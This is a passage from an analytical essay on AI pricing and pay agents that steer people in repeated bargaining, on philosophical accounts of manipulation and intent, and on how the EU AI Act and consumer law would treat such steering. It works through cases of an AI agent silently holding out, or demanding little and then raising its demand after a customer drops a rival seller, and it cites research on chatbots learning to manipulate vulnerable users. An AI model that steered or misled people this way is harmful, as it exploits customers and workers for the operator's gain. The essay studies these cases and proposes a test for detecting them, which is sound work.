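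Susser and colleagues reply to Sunstein that a rough understanding of an influence's purpose is enough. The extortioner could meet that standard by telling people, "However you play, I will gain three times as much as you." People would learn more from this than from the probabilities.

People can also learn a fixed strategy without being told about it, so if a silent agent really never changes its demand, they are uninformed only for a while. But if the agent would settle for 5 after 40 rounds, its first 39 demands mislead people about how it will respond if they keep refusing.

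The main objection to this boundary is that an open commitment can still be unfair or coercive. Suppose the only pharmacy in a remote town announces that it will keep 6 of every 10 units gained from each sale. Its customers understand the terms but have to accept them. The pricing rule in Brown and MacKay's model is also open, and they call its effect coercion.

One reply is that unfairness and manipulation are different wrongs. Manipulation interferes with how people decide, whereas the pharmacy's customers decide clearly and still get less than they should. The remedies also differ, because telling people the truth can end manipulation, while these customers need a second pharmacy or a limit on prices.

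The philosopher Sophie Gibert doubts that manipulation is a separate wrong. She argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is because it violates some other right. Even if she is correct, it still matters whether better information would solve the problem.

Better information can leave people with worse terms. Suppose an AI and a person who remembers every round have played 5-5 for 100 rounds and have 100 rounds left. Silently holding out for 6 would take 25 rounds and leave the AI 50 units worse off than an even split, so it stays at 5 and earns 500. If the AI could make a believable announcement that it would demand 6, it would earn 600, and the person's income would fall from 500 to 400.

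With 200 rounds left, the AI would hold out even without an announcement, and the announcement would save the person 100 units. A law that required agents only to disclose their bargaining strategies would therefore help people in long relationships but could hurt them in short ones.

### Steering that nobody planned

Susser and colleagues say that manipulation has to be intentional, but an AI agent can learn to steer people without anyone asking it to. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) explains that training a chatbot to get positive feedback gives it an incentive to manipulate users who are vulnerable to it. Similarly, training a pricing agent to maximize its income over a year gives it an incentive to hold out whenever that pays.

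Carroll and colleagues use a notion of intent that doesn't require consciousness. They discuss several tests for it, which can give different answers. Under Henry Ashton's definition, a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. The machine in the last cursor experiment, which revised its rule by comparing costs, doesn't clearly meet the foresight requirement because it had no model of the person.

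Zachary Kenton and colleagues instead ask whether a system would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The cursor machine would have settled on a different rule if people had responded differently, because it kept whichever changes lowered its cost function.

A language-model agent that always opens with 6 because training rewarded it might fail both tests. It might not predict anyone's reaction, and it might keep demanding 6 even if customers stopped giving in. Any selection for steering would have happened during training or when the company chose among versions. Carroll and colleagues warn that repeatedly retraining and tuning recommender systems can favor long-term manipulation even if each version is trained only on short-term results. Similarly, a company that keeps whichever version earns the most over a year could select an agent that steers well without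 knowing why it succeeds.

To look for steering without inspecting an agent's parameters, researchers could pair the agent with two kinds of simulated customers, those who remember only the last 20 rounds and those who remember every round. The test would begin after 100 rounds at 5-5, with 100 left to play. Holding out for 6 benefits the agent only against the forgetful customers. If the agent learns which kind it is facing and keeps demanding 6 only from the forgetful ones, it is adjusting its behavior to how customers learn. Treating both groups the same would not show this, because the agent may simply be stubborn.

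Philosophers can classify unplanned steering by dropping the requirement of intent, or by saying that algorithms manipulate only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk defines manipulation as influence exerted without concern for whether it gives people good reasons to act. A related test is whether the designer took enough care to avoid manipulation. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing intent to an AI based on its designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's aims, or the foreseeable effects. It adds that an AI would generally not meet a criminal-law test that requires a guilty mind.

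It seems most practical to judge whether the designer took enough care. A company that rewards its agent for long-run income has reason to expect steering, because researchers have published both the theory and working methods. If the company doesn't check for steering, it is at least careless, whether or not the agent's own behavior counts as manipulation.

### The European ban on manipulative techniques

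Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bars companies from selling or using AI systems that employ "subliminal", "purposefully manipulative" or "deceptive" techniques if the techniques materially distort people's behavior and cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) introduces guidance on how to read this and the Act's other prohibitions. The guidance isn't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the Act is interpreted.

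Interpretations differ on whether the word "purposefully" in the EU AI Act's ban excludes unplanned steering. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, read it as requiring the kind of intent that Carroll and colleagues describe, which would separate systematic manipulation from accidents. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's guidelines apply the ban more broadly, even if the company didn't intend to manipulate anyone, unless the effect was incidental and the company took suitable precautions. An agent that learned to steer people only as a result of its training could therefore fall under the ban.

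Steering a learner counts as manipulation only if it meets all the conditions. The table applies them to the silent holdout and to the AI that demands little until the customer gives up the other seller.

| Condition | Holds out silently | Demands little, then 6 |
|---|---|---|
| A company sells or uses the AI system | Yes | Yes |
| The system uses a prohibited technique | Doubtful if its demands are clear | Probably |
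| It substantially impairs informed decisions | Doubtful | Probably |
| Significant harm is likely | Depends on the stakes | Depends on the stakes |
| The technique plausibly causes the distortion and the harm | The harm, but perhaps no distortion | Yes |

The guidelines describe manipulative techniques as exploiting biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make people easier to influence. A lawyer could argue that the silent holdout exploits the predictable way people learn. But the law also requires that the technique impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. Someone who faces a demand of 6 and knows that 4 is the most they can get isn't obviously misinformed, even though they would rather have kept the even split. The customer who gave up the other seller has a better case, because they relied on an expectation that the AI created in order to break it.

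Financial harm can qualify, and the guidelines list severity, scale, duration, reversibility, cumulative effects and the vulnerability of the people affected as factors. If a unit is worth €1, a customer makes one deal a week and the AI holds out for 25 weeks, the customer loses €125 in that time and another €27 in the rest of the year. A million such customers would lose €152 million, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the effect on individuals must also be significant, and €152 a year probably wouldn't be for most people.

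Pay negotiations could be different. If a delivery platform's AI moves drivers from an even split to 6-4 in the platform's favor, their share falls by a fifth, so a driver who was earning €2,500 a month would lose €500 a month. The loss could last, because a convention can persist after the platform replaces the agent. If the AI targeted drivers because they were poor, a related ban on exploiting people's age, disability or economic situation might also apply.

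The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* call for reading the bans narrowly because violations carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities enforce the bans on their own initiative or after a complaint. Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, reported in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (September 2026) that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited practices.

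Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate AI models, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On December 2, Article 5 gained bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Neither change deals specifically with bargaining.

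A customer might do better under the EU's consumer law, which still applies alongside the AI Act. Under that law, a commercial practice materially distorts behavior if it is likely to influence an average consumer's decision about a transaction. That could help the customer whom the AI misled into giving up another seller, but it would probably do little for one whom the AI told from the start that it would always demand 6.
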